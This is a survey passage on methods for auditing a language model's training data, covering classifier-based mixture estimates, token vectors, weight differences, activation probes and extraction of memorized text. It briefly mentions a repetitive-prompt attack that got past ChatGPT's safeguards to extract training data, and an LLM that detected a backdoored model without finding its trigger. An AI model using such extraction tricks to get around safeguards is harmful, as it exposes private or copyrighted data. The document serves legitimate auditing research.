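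Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts per model and had GPT-4o-mini sort them into categories. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 86% of 258 documents. The researchers then compared each category's share of the generated text with its share of the training corpus, using models trained on one of three public corpora. The correlation was 0.92 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books.

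The p-values imply that about 28 models went into these correlations, but three corpora provide only three true values per category. One of the three, RefinedWeb, consists entirely of web pages, which makes a high correlation for web text easier to achieve. Correlation also doesn't measure scale. If the share of code in every model's output were exactly half the share in its training data, the correlation for code would still be perfect. The low figure for books may be partly due to the classifier, which checked for web text first and defined it very broadly.

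Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Agent*, studied how many samples an estimate needs. They used a classifier to sort text generated by five Pythia models into 26 topics, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated shares and the true ones. This divergence is zero for a perfect estimate, and a value of 0.1 guarantees an overlap accuracy of at least about 78%. The divergence fell below 0.1 with just over 2,000 samples for four of the five models, and most estimates stopped changing after about 4,000. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, possibly because the classifier could sort their text more reliably.

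A few thousand samples are enough to make chance a minor source of error. With 4,000, the standard error on a share of 10% is about half a percentage point. More samples won't correct the estimate if the model writes some kinds of text too often or the classifier mislabels them.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

LLMSurgeon, the method that Luo and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tries to remove the classifier's errors from the estimate. It needs only generated text:

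1. The auditor chooses $K$ categories, collects reference documents for each and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The standard setting is 5,000 documents per category.
2. The auditor runs the classifier on other reference documents to measure its mistakes. The results go into a confusion matrix $C$, in which $C_{ij}$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to category $j$ when the document really belongs to category $i$.
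3. The auditor samples text from the model with neutral prompts, runs the classifier on it and averages the probabilities for each category. The result is a list of observed shares, $\bar{p}$.
4. The auditor looks for the true shares $\pi$ that would best explain the observed ones.

If the model's text really has shares $\pi$, the classifier should report $\sum_i \pi_i C_{ij}$ for category $j$, or $C^\top \pi$ for all the categories together. LLMSurgeon therefore solves

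$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \left\| C^\top \pi - \bar{p} \right\|^2, \qquad \pi_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1.$$

Take an auditor who wants to separate agent trajectories from ordinary code. On reference documents, the classifier labels 10% of the ordinary code and 70% of the trajectories as trajectories. The auditor then samples from the model, and 16% of the samples get that label. If trajectories make up a share $\pi$ of the samples, then

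$$0.10(1-\pi) + 0.70\pi = 0.16,$$

and $\pi$ is 10%. The raw count of 16% was too high because more than half of the samples with that label were ordinary code.

The calculation relies on the label-shift assumption that the proportions of the categories may differ between the reference documents and the generated text, but each category looks the same in both. Generated code has to resemble the reference code closely enough for the classifier to make the same mistakes on it. Suppose the model's code contains more terminal output than the reference code, and the classifier wrongly labels 13% of the generated code as trajectories instead of 10%. The right estimate is then (0.16 − 0.13) / (0.70 − 0.13), or about 5%. This three-point change in one error rate halves the estimate, whereas the standard error from using 4,000 samples would be only about one point.

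The same mistake can lead an auditor to report trajectories when the model generated none. If the model wrote only ordinary code and the classifier mislabelled 13% of it as trajectories, an auditor who relied on the 10% figure would estimate that 5% of the samples were trajectories.

Even a perfect correction would recover only the shares in the generated text. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these can differ from the shares in the training corpus, so the auditor has to assume that the two are close.

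### How accurate the estimates are

Luo and colleagues tested LLMSurgeon on open models with published mixtures. The table gives overlap accuracy in percent, with and without the correction. The last column shows the accuracy an auditor could get without querying the model. For six categories, this auditor guesses the mixture Meta published for LLaMA, or OLMo-1B's mixture when LLaMA is the model being tested. For 17 categories, the auditor guesses equal shares.

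| Model | Categories | Classifier alone | LLMSurgeon | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 90.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 6 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 90.7 |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Amber | 6 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 81.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 6 | – | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| Olmo 3 | 6 | – | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 17 | – | 61.9 | 52.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 17 | – | 63.2 | 52.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 17 | – | 66.0 | 52.3 |
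| StarCoder | 87 | 26.5 | 30.4 | – |

Most of the accuracy comes from sampling text from the model and classifying it. The correction adds less than two points with six categories and about four with StarCoder's 87 programming languages.

Scores of about 95% are also less impressive than they seem, because most of these corpora are mainly web pages. The guess scores only about four points lower than LLMSurgeon on LLaMA and OLMo-1B, and it scores higher on Amber and Olmo 3. LLMSurgeon has a clearer advantage with 17 categories, where it scores 10 to 14 points higher than equal shares.

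Luo and colleagues compared their method with 11 others, mostly membership tests. They adapted the membership tests by running each one on the same number of documents from every category and counting the hits. Most of these scored about 35% on LLaMA 7B and between 52% and 56% on the smaller Pile models. Guessing equal shares for every category would score 35% and 52%, so the hit counts contained little or no information about the mixture.

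Errors on individual categories matter more to an auditor looking for something rare. arXiv papers and StackExchange pages each made up about 2.5% of LLaMA's training data, but LLMSurgeon estimated less than 0.1% for each. Its estimates for OLMo-1B have the same problem. It can also greatly overestimate small categories. Summaries of medical research grants made up 0.35% of Pythia 12B's corpus, but LLMSurgeon estimated 7.5%. It also estimated 4.7% for full medical papers, which made up 16.7%, so it may have confused the two.

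The estimates for StarCoder are close to useless. LLMSurgeon put Java at zero, although it was the largest language at 13% of the corpus, and put Python at 27% instead of 9%. The mean absolute error, which Luo and colleagues cite as low, was 1.8 percentage points, and the highest possible with 87 categories is 2.3.

### The held-out test on Olmo 3

Luo and colleagues fixed all their settings on earlier OLMo models before they tried Olmo 3, because adjusting a method until it works on known models can produce good results by accident. They estimated that web pages made up 75.4% of Olmo 3's data mixture, close to the published 76.9%. Their estimates were less accurate for books (3.4%, compared with a published 12.6%) and code (12.4%, compared with 7.1%).

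Part of this mismatch may come from the published shares that the test uses for comparison. According to the developer's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the 12.6% consists of scientific PDFs, which a classifier trained on books might not recognize, and the 2.6% that the test counts as StackExchange consists of web pages about mathematics. The published shares also describe only the first stage of pretraining, and the developer saved question-and-answer and chat data for later stages.

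The unit of counting may also matter, since the published shares are measured in tokens. By number of documents, the PDFs made up only 2.2% of the same mixture and code 13.7%. These figures are much closer to LLMSurgeon's estimates, and using document shares throughout would raise its overlap accuracy from 86.4% to 90.5%.

LLaMA doesn't fit this explanation. Books are so long that they must have been a tiny fraction of its documents, yet LLMSurgeon's estimate for the 7B model almost exactly matched their 4.5% share of the tokens. The prompts might explain the difference. A neutral sentence can occur in the middle of a book, so a model may continue it as part of a long document, whereas a start token marks the beginning of a document. Until somebody tests this, an auditor can't be sure whether an estimate is a share of documents or of tokens. For trajectories, the two shares could differ by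 a factor of 20.

### Mixtures chosen by the researchers

Luo and colleagues also trained several small GPT-2 models on mixtures they chose. In one experiment, they replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens with toxic text from a public collection and added "toxic" to the list of categories. LLMSurgeon's estimates of the toxic share were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, respectively.

This is the best evidence that the method can measure a small category. The estimates are in the right order and within three points of the truth. But they are all too high by a similar amount, which suggests that the method might still have estimated 2% or 3% for a model trained without the toxic data. Luo and colleagues list no such control. The category was also probably easy to measure. The collection, RealToxicityPrompts, has only about 100,000 short passages, and 5% of the training data came to about 600 million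 tokens, so the training data presumably repeated each passage many times.

The other GPT-2 models were trained on mixtures of seven ordinary categories. Overlap accuracy was 87.5% for a mixture that was mostly web pages, 75.6% for a balanced one and 50.2% for one that was 70% books. Accuracy was therefore lowest on the most unusual mixture, which is a problem for an auditor trying to find out whether a developer did something unusual.

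### Categories that overlap

LLaMA's training data included both Common Crawl pages and C4, a filtered selection of Common Crawl pages. The table combines them into one category. When Luo and colleagues estimated them separately, accuracy fell from 95% to 42% for LLaMA 7B and from 94% to 20% for OLMo-1B.

Suppose a classifier labels 52% of C4 pages and 48% of other Common Crawl pages as C4. If 50% of the samples get the label, C4's estimated share is (0.50 − 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.48), or 50%. If 51% get it, the estimate is 75%. The correction changes little when the classifier separates the two categories well, but when the classifier can barely tell them apart, the correction magnifies small errors in the observed shares because it divides by the difference between the two rates.

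Merging the categories solves the problem only if the auditor doesn't need to distinguish them. An auditor who merged trajectories with code would probably get a more stable estimate, but couldn't use it to answer the question about agent data.

### The choice of prompt

Luo and colleagues sampled with neutral prompts because other styles can bias a model towards particular kinds of text. The table shows how overlap accuracy changed with prompt style.

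| Prompt style | LLaMA 7B | OLMo-1B | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95.1 | 94.5 | 78.9 |
| Expository | 90.6 | 22.7 | 91.5 |
| Conversational | 85.7 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Coding | 66.7 | 22.7 | 36.8 |

Coding prompts predictably produce too much code. The expository prompts are more worrying, because they gave a better estimate than neutral prompts for Amber but a very poor one for OLMo-1B. The researchers could tell which style worked because they knew the true mixtures. An auditor wouldn't know them, and would have no sure way to choose between conflicting estimates. Estimates that barely changed with the style of prompt would be mildly encouraging.

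### Models after post-training

Post-training changes what a model writes, often by a lot. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-trained versions on open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food. Across 50 samples, the instruction-trained versions covered a much narrower range of topics.

Reinforcement learning can remove some kinds of text from a model's output almost entirely. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematical documents and sets of worked problems. Each set had a recognizable format, so the researchers could tell which one an answer resembled. One corpus contained 12.3 million problems from TinyGSM and 7.2 million from four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its answers to new questions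 and the TinyGSM format for 28%. Afterwards, it used the TinyGSM format for nearly all of them.

Before reinforcement learning, the set with fewer examples accounted for most of the answers, and the shares stayed about the same when Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of copies to eight. The proportions of formats in a base model's answers therefore need not match those in its training data, which is a problem for the whole approach. The results don't directly contradict the evidence from start tokens, because the models were answering mathematics questions instead of generating samples without a topic. With eight copies, reinforcement learning led the model to use the OpenMathInstruct1 format almost exclusively. An auditor who sampled the models only after reinforcement learning could easily conclude that each had trained on a single set of problems.

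Samples from post-trained models are hard to interpret, as the gpt-oss models illustrate. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 samples from 16 models, using short openings such as "Actually," without the chat format. With the chat format, the models often just asked what the user wanted. The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their samples and mathematics in 24.6%, a higher combined share than any other family. Much of the programming text was about competition-style algorithm problems.

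These shares fit OpenAI's description of a pretraining corpus with a focus on science and coding, but they would also fit an ordinary corpus followed by a lot of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics. Similarly, Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen models often write multiple-choice questions because they trained on many exams, but those exams could have been in the pretraining corpus or in later training data. Generated text alone can't show which stage is responsible, though an auditor who has the weights can examine them for other signs of the mixture.

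A topic that rarely appears in the samples may still have been in the training data. The gpt-oss models wrote about law in less than 0.2% of samples, but Kwon and Zou note that these models aren't necessarily worse than others on tests of legal knowledge. The sampling settings may have made rare topics even rarer by excluding the least likely tokens at each step. The samples also needed cleaning because 6.8% of them ended up repeating a phrase.

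### Categories missing from the list

Like the linear program for tokenizers, LLMSurgeon has no category for "something else", so it assigns an unlisted category's share to the listed categories that the classifier rates as most similar. The remaining mismatch between $C^\top \hat{\pi}$ and $\bar{p}$ might reveal this error, but it will be small if the classifier scores trajectories like a blend of code and technical prose.

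The toxic-text experiment suggests that adding the right category can work, but the researchers knew which collection to add. An auditor wouldn't know which scaffolds the developer used. If the auditor's examples all came from one scaffold, the classifier might mostly learn that scaffold's markers, and would then label another developer's trajectories as code.

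## Evidence of training data in the model's weights

An auditor who has downloaded the weights can look for traces of training that don't show up in generated text. Researchers have looked for them in token vectors, in the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and in the activations a model computes as it processes text. Token vectors can give good evidence that a string was or wasn't in the training data. None of these approaches has yet produced a reliable estimate of a large language model's data mixture.

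### Tokens that never occurred in training

A language model has an input vector for each token in its vocabulary, which it looks up whenever the token occurs. It also has output vectors, which it uses to score candidates for the next token. If the two sets are separate, a token's input vector responds to the training data only when that token occurs. The rest of the time, the only thing that changes it is weight decay, a common rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. After $n$ steps without the token, the vector's length is

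$$\|e_n\| = (1-\eta\lambda)^n\,\|e_0\|,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a token that never occurs loses 95% of its length in 100,000 steps. A very short vector therefore suggests that the token was absent from the training data.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed this into a systematic test. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, they measured how closely a token's vector points in the direction shared by tokens known to be unused. In OLMo v1.7, an open model with seven billion parameters, both measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. When they prompted the model to repeat each token, it failed on 191 of 49,575 tokens, and 175 of these were among the 993 with the most suspicious vectors.

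These vectors can provide evidence about a model's training data even if the developer reused an old tokenizer. Pythia and OLMo v1.7 both use a tokenizer built from the Pile, but only Pythia trained on the Pile. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 undertrained tokens in a Pythia model and 178 in OLMo v1.7. Some strings that were common in the Pile were evidently very rare in OLMo's corpus.

A trained vector is harder to interpret than an untrained one. Land and Bartolo often found that tokens reserved for special purposes had occurred in training, probably because they appear in code repositories and programming guides. A trained vector for a tool-call marker might likewise come from documentation rather than agent trajectories.

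### Unusual strings in gpt-oss

A September 2025 analysis of gpt-oss measured the length of every token's input vector. About 936 vectors had lengths of around 2, while the longest were over 200. The short vectors belonged mostly to reserved tokens and stray bytes, which had probably never occurred in training.

The English tokens with the longest vectors included "accordingly", "code", "Moreover", "logic" and "thereby". The analysis offered two possible explanations, but the lengths alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Reinforcement learning on code might have come last, while weight decay slightly shrank the vectors of other tokens. Alternatively, training might make larger changes to the vectors of words used in reasoning.

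Some of the other long vectors belonged to Abkhaz words and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites, which is more surprising because both should be rare in a filtered corpus. In OLMo, rarer tokens had shorter vectors, so gpt-oss doesn't follow the same pattern. One possible reason is that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a rare token's vector can move a long way each time the token occurs. Whatever the reason, an auditor can't infer a token's frequency in gpt-oss's training data directly from the length of its vector.

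The analysis then tested whether several models could translate about 50 of the Chinese phrases and name their language, with four attempts each. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, so the public gpt-oss weights could help choose phrases for testing GPT-5, whose weights are secret. Each phrase is a single token for these models, so they can't work out its meaning from its characters and must have learned it in training. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, presumably because its tokenizer splits the phrases into familiar pieces. The five gpt-oss and GPT-5 models tested recognized some phrases every time, but 11 of the 49 phrases listed were never recognized by any of them.

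The vectors of the unrecognized phrases were roughly a hundred times as long as those of unused tokens. The analysis's conclusion that the phrases were probably not in the training data is therefore doubtful. It seems more likely that they occurred too rarely for the models to learn their meaning.

The analysis concluded from the recognized phrases that both model families had trained on phrases from adult websites. Recognition is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but much weaker evidence that the websites were. GitHub, the code-hosting site, has spam repositories that contain such phrases, as well as blocklists for content filters. A developer could have excluded every adult website and still trained on these lists. The models tended to give more correct answers for phrases with more GitHub search results (a rank correlation of 0.448), but those phrases may also be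 more common elsewhere on the web, so the correlation doesn't show where OpenAI got them.

### Clusters in the output layer

An auditor can also search the output layer for groups of related tokens. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, does this with singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix of output vectors into directions ordered by their influence on the token scores:

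$$W = USV^\top.$$

Each column of $U$ contains a score for every token along one direction, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens form a cluster that a person can read. Miyashita measures how tight a cluster is by the average cosine similarity between its vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way.

The tightest cluster in Google's Gemma 2 2B, at 0.88, consisted of spellings from English books printed before the nineteenth century, whose long "s" looks like an "f". In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the tightest clusters were Korean characters. The clusters in gpt-oss-120b were looser and included punctuation, words from formal specifications, and software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Miyashita infers that Gemma's corpus contained a substantial amount of digitized historical text and Qwen's a lot of Korean.

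The developers plausibly trained on some text of these kinds, but the tightness of a cluster does not measure how much. Tokens can have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, whether they make up 5% of a corpus or 0.05%. Miyashita did not test the method on a model with a known data mixture. Software terms would presumably form a cluster in any model trained on code, so finding one in gpt-oss is little evidence of how much code OpenAI used.

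Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can help show when a cluster formed. Gemma's clusters hardly changed in post-training, so they must have formed earlier. In Qwen, some clusters of brackets became clusters of words from several languages.

Miyashita also adds up each token's contributions across all directions, giving more weight to the more influential directions. The average token in gpt-oss-120b scored 9.95, the lowest reserved tokens about 0.63, and a group of Chinese lottery phrases about 0.87. Similar phrases had some of the longest input vectors in the September analysis, yet their output vectors look almost unused. Both results would make sense if the phrases occurred in training, but only rarely.

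### Comparing a base model with its descendant

If a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, the auditor can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to see what fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies singular value decomposition to this difference and argues that its main directions correspond to the key capabilities that fine-tuning added. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text.

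According to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), the leading method based on activations gives only a vague description of what the fine-tuning data is about. The paper's own method needs only the base and fine-tuned models' output scores for each possible next token. It generates text from a deliberately vague opening and exaggerates the difference between the two models at every token. The resulting text contained facts the researchers had planted in the fine-tuning data. It also contained a fictional character they hadn't intended to plant. The language model that wrote the data had kept reusing that character.

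These results come from narrow fine-tuning, in which a model trains on many documents about nearly the same topic. Ordinary post-training mixes many kinds of data, so the difference it leaves is probably harder to interpret.

### Finding substitutes for the training data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for public texts that would have changed the base model in the same way as the real data. Training on a text $x$ moves the weights in the direction that lowers its loss, $-\nabla\ell(x)$. Their method, SELECT, looks for a set of texts $B$ whose combined updates point from the base weights $\theta_0$ towards the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$:

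$$\sum_{x\in B} -\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0) \approx c\,(\theta_f-\theta_0), \qquad c>0.$$

It adds texts one at a time, because the texts that match best individually may be nearly identical. Suppose a model has two weights and fine-tuning raised both by the same amount. Three texts would change the weights by (3, 1), (3, 0.9) and (0.5, 2). The first two have the highest individual scores, but together they mostly change the first weight. The first and third add up to (3.5, 3), which is much closer to an equal increase in both weights.

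Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples from each of three classification tasks. They then labelled 10,000 Wikipedia passages with the fine-tuned model, used SELECT to choose 1,000 of them, and trained a new model on those. The table shows the new model's percentage accuracy on each task.

| Training data | AG News (news topics) | DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | IMDB (film reviews) |
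|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Best individual matches | 48.0 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| SELECT | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Real training data | 88.3 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

On AG News, SELECT closed most of the gap between random passages and the real training data, even though the passages it chose came from Wikipedia and the real data was news articles. An auditor who reported those passages as the training data would have been wrong about every one. In a test with a larger pool, choosing from AG News articles gave an accuracy of 81.8%, while choosing from Wikipedia gave 79.2%. A text can therefore be a useful substitute for the training data without being good evidence that the developer trained on text from the same source.

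Direct comparisons with the real data support the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the selected texts and the real ones. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random passages and only slightly lower, 1.07, for the passages SELECT chose. It was 0.685 in a separate check that replaced selected texts with real ones.

They also tested Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. SELECT's texts lowered the perplexity from 3.31 to 2.30, close to the 2.01 achieved with the real data. The distance fell only from 1.331 to 1.329.

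Some of the information in the classification tests came from the labels, which the fine-tuned model had supplied. Even random passages with these labels gave 65.6% accuracy on AG News, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four topics.

Morris and colleagues suggest that SELECT might find the real data if that data had leaked into the public pool. When they added real examples to the pool, accuracy and similarity improved as the share of real examples rose from about 10% to 90%. But random selection would also pick more real examples from such a pool, so this is weak evidence that SELECT can identify them.

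For a model that uses tools, SELECT might choose programming tutorials and terminal logs. A new model trained on those texts might learn some of the same skills even if the original model's developer had used none of them.

### Estimating a fine-tuning mixture with WARP

A method from July 2026 uses similar calculations to estimate proportions. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, assume that the auditor has the base and fine-tuned weights, along with labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. The method has four steps:

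1. The auditor blends the two sets of weights to imitate checkpoints from the training run, which developers rarely release:
$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t < 1.$$
Here $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model, and a larger $\alpha_t$ stands for a later checkpoint.
2. For each sample $i$, the auditor computes the gradient $g_i$ at that checkpoint and measures how far training on the sample would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model:
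$$m_{i,t} = \frac{\langle -g_i(\tilde\theta_t),\, v_t\rangle}{\|v_t\|}, \qquad v_t = \theta_{\text{ref}}-\tilde\theta_t.$$
3. The auditor rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1 and averages them within each category.
4. The auditor converts the averages into shares of the mixture.

The simplest conversion averages each category's scores over all the checkpoints and applies a softmax function:

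$$\hat\pi_k = \frac{\exp(\bar m_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\bar m_j/\tau)}.$$

Suppose three categories have averages of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With $\tau = 0.2$, the estimated shares are 63%, 23% and 14%. With $\tau = 0.1$, they are 84%, 11% and 4%. The ranking stays the same, but the proportions depend heavily on $\tau$, which the auditor has to choose.

The auditor can instead learn the conversion. They fine-tune the base model on many known mixtures, calculate the scores for each resulting model and train a small neural network to predict the mixture from the scores. This avoids the arbitrary setting but requires dozens of extra training runs.

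The researchers tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2, two small, old language models, using four labelled text datasets. They treated the classes in each dataset, such as business and sports news, as the categories of a mixture. For each dataset they drew 40 mixtures and fine-tuned both models on 5,000 examples from each. The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over the four datasets. An error of 0.01 means that the estimated share of a category was off by one percentage point on average.

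| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting hits from a membership test | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a neural network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| The same, using real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

WARP's result for BERT is fairly good, but its result for GPT-2, which is closer to a modern language model, is only about a third better than guessing equal shares. On the dataset with ten categories, WARP's best error for GPT-2 was 0.063, compared with 0.069 for equal shares and 0.059 for the membership test. The softmax version also did worse than the membership test on BERT, although the researchers had tuned the test's threshold with knowledge an auditor wouldn't have.

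Surprisingly, blended checkpoints gave better results than real ones. The researchers suggest that real training paths are noisy, while blending produces a smooth path that is easier for the neural network to interpret. WARP also worked about as well on GPT-2 models that had trained well past convergence.

Post-training a commercial model is very different from training on 5,000 labelled examples. The researchers leave open whether blending still works after mid-training, training on demonstrations and preference training, each of which has a different objective. Reinforcement learning on a model's own trajectories would be an especially poor fit, because it doesn't imitate a fixed set of texts. WARP also can't estimate the pretraining mixture from a base model and its descendant, because the difference between their weights reflects only later training. Both WARP and SELECT require the base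 weights, which an auditor doesn't have for gpt-oss.

### Probes on internal activations

Some researchers suspect that a model's activations on a text contain evidence that it was trained on that text, even when its loss doesn't reveal this. They look for this evidence by training a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the model's activations on texts suspected of being in the training data from those on texts that were not. As with early membership tests, the probe may succeed only because the two sets of texts differ in date or style.

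*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a test for benchmark questions that tries to remove such differences. Readers should be unable to tell the reference questions from the suspect ones, and Braun checks this with a blind classifier like the one Das and colleagues used. The probe uses activations from before the model processes the answer. Otherwise, the probe might detect that the model can solve the question, which the model may be able to do without having trained on it.

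Another control compares layers. Even two sets of unused texts may be easier to tell apart in some layers than in others, so Braun splits the reference questions into two groups that differ in some surface feature and trains a "placebo" probe on them. If $A_\ell$ is the accuracy of the real probe at layer $\ell$ and $B_\ell$ that of the placebo, the test statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - B_\ell), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0.$$

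Suppose two layers have weights of −1 and 1. From the first layer to the second, the real probe's accuracy rises from 52% to 58% and the placebo's from 52% to 55%, so $T$ is 0.03. Raising the real probe's accuracy by five points in both layers would leave $T$ unchanged. This matters because the overall level of accuracy was a bad measure in simulations. When Braun compared the probe's accuracy with that of a text classifier, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 99% as the classifier received more features. The test shuffles the labels and retrains the probe many times to see how large $T$ gets by chance.

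Braun first applied the test to small Pythia models. On WikiMIA, the blind classifier was already about 86% accurate, so the test returned no verdict. On well-matched texts from the Pile, the classifier did no better than chance, and the test found no sign of training.

A harder trial used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose creators had deliberately put a random part of a benchmark into its training data. One of four comparisons, on questions with seven copies in the corpus, gave a p-value of 0.0075. Questions with 50 copies should have been easier to detect, but the comparisons using them gave 0.210 and 0.080. Braun then found that the placebo estimate varied more from one split to another than the statistic varied by chance. Allowing for this raised the p-value of 0.0075 to 0.0745, and none of the comparisons was significant.

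The controls prevented a false alarm, but the test also missed training data that the model had seen 50 times. An earlier probe without these controls did little better on fair comparisons. According to Braun, its AUC was 69.8% on WikiMIA but only 54.0% and 51.9% on benchmark questions with one or two copies in the training data. The activations might still contain a signal that a linear probe can't detect. Braun also warns that a developer could deliberately remove the signal while keeping most of the benefit of the training data.

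### Language models that interpret weights

An auditor could also give the weights to a language model and ask what the network was trained on. Researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could identify the purpose of small networks from their raw weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) confirmed the main results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 trials, three for each of four game-playing networks. Both models' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were getting information from them.

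On three newly invented games, however, Astra mostly worked out where objects appeared on the board, which a simple heatmap also shows. It usually missed the rules and often named a familiar game instead. In a test closer to an audit, Astra correctly picked out a small language model trained on poisoned data in all 10 runs. But it never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour, and it never described the behaviour.

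In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) argues that interpreters of this kind fill in the meaning from prior knowledge. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without any class names or tools. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a famous dataset of animals and vehicles, but gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photos of fast food. It said that networks trained on Japanese characters had been trained on MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits. It was also 70% confident that one network classified animal photos, when that network actually classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy.

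The most informative test changed only the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs. Claude still found which four outputs belonged together, so it was reading real structure. But it named them as if they were in the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. With shuffled weights, it still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Ahmed tested one model, mostly with single runs, and an interpreter that could run code might do better.

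The objection applies equally to people. An analyst who knows that OpenAI describes gpt-oss as focused on coding may take a cluster of software terms as confirmation, while one who expects agent data may take the same cluster as evidence of that. A fairer test would mix the audited weights with those of comparable models trained with and without agent trajectories, and hide from the interpreter which was which.

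## Probing base models for memorized text and learned formats

An auditor who suspects that a model had certain training can write a prompt that the model should handle well only if it did. The strongest evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. A correct detail that nothing in the prompt implies, such as the name of a function in a bug fix, is weaker evidence because the model may have worked it out. A format habit, such as answering questions better in one layout than in another, is weaker still. These tests work best on base models, since post-training can teach a model new formats and discourage it from reciting memorized text.

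### Verbatim reproduction

Researchers call it extraction when a prompt gets a model to reproduce its training data. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated it on large language models in 2021. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks recovered hundreds of passages, some rare or sensitive. It also reports later findings that extraction is easier with larger models and with text that is repeated more often in the training data.

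The usual test is to prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether it generates the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes this test and two results that went well beyond it. In 2023, researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and extract training data. More recently, others started with a short piece of the real text and extracted entire copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B.

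A model can also reproduce a text exactly without having memorized it. The text may be so predictable that any good model would write it, or the prompt may reveal it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) repeats a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which had seemed to show that Llama 2 had memorized it. But it also worked on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, which Llama 2 could not have memorized because its training had ended years earlier.

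Their remedy is to run the same procedure on matched text that the model can't have seen. The score is the probability of generating the whole ending $y$ after the prompt $p$:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}).$$

The auditor computes this score for the suspect passage and for $N$ matched passages from outside the training data, then calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of outside passages scoring at least as high}}{N+1}.$$

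If four of 999 outside passages score at least as high as the suspect passage, $\hat p$ is 0.005. A suspect passage that was also outside the training data, and came from the same kind of source, would have at most a 0.5% chance of getting a value of 0.005 or less. With only 99 outside passages, $\hat p$ could not fall below 0.01.

For Wikipedia passages, the base version of OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token endings from its training data and 1.84% of endings from outside it. Cooper and colleagues conclude that roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. The true share could be higher, because they suggest using later Wikipedia entries as outside text for earlier ones, and newer articles tend to be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training, as the work on membership tests showed.

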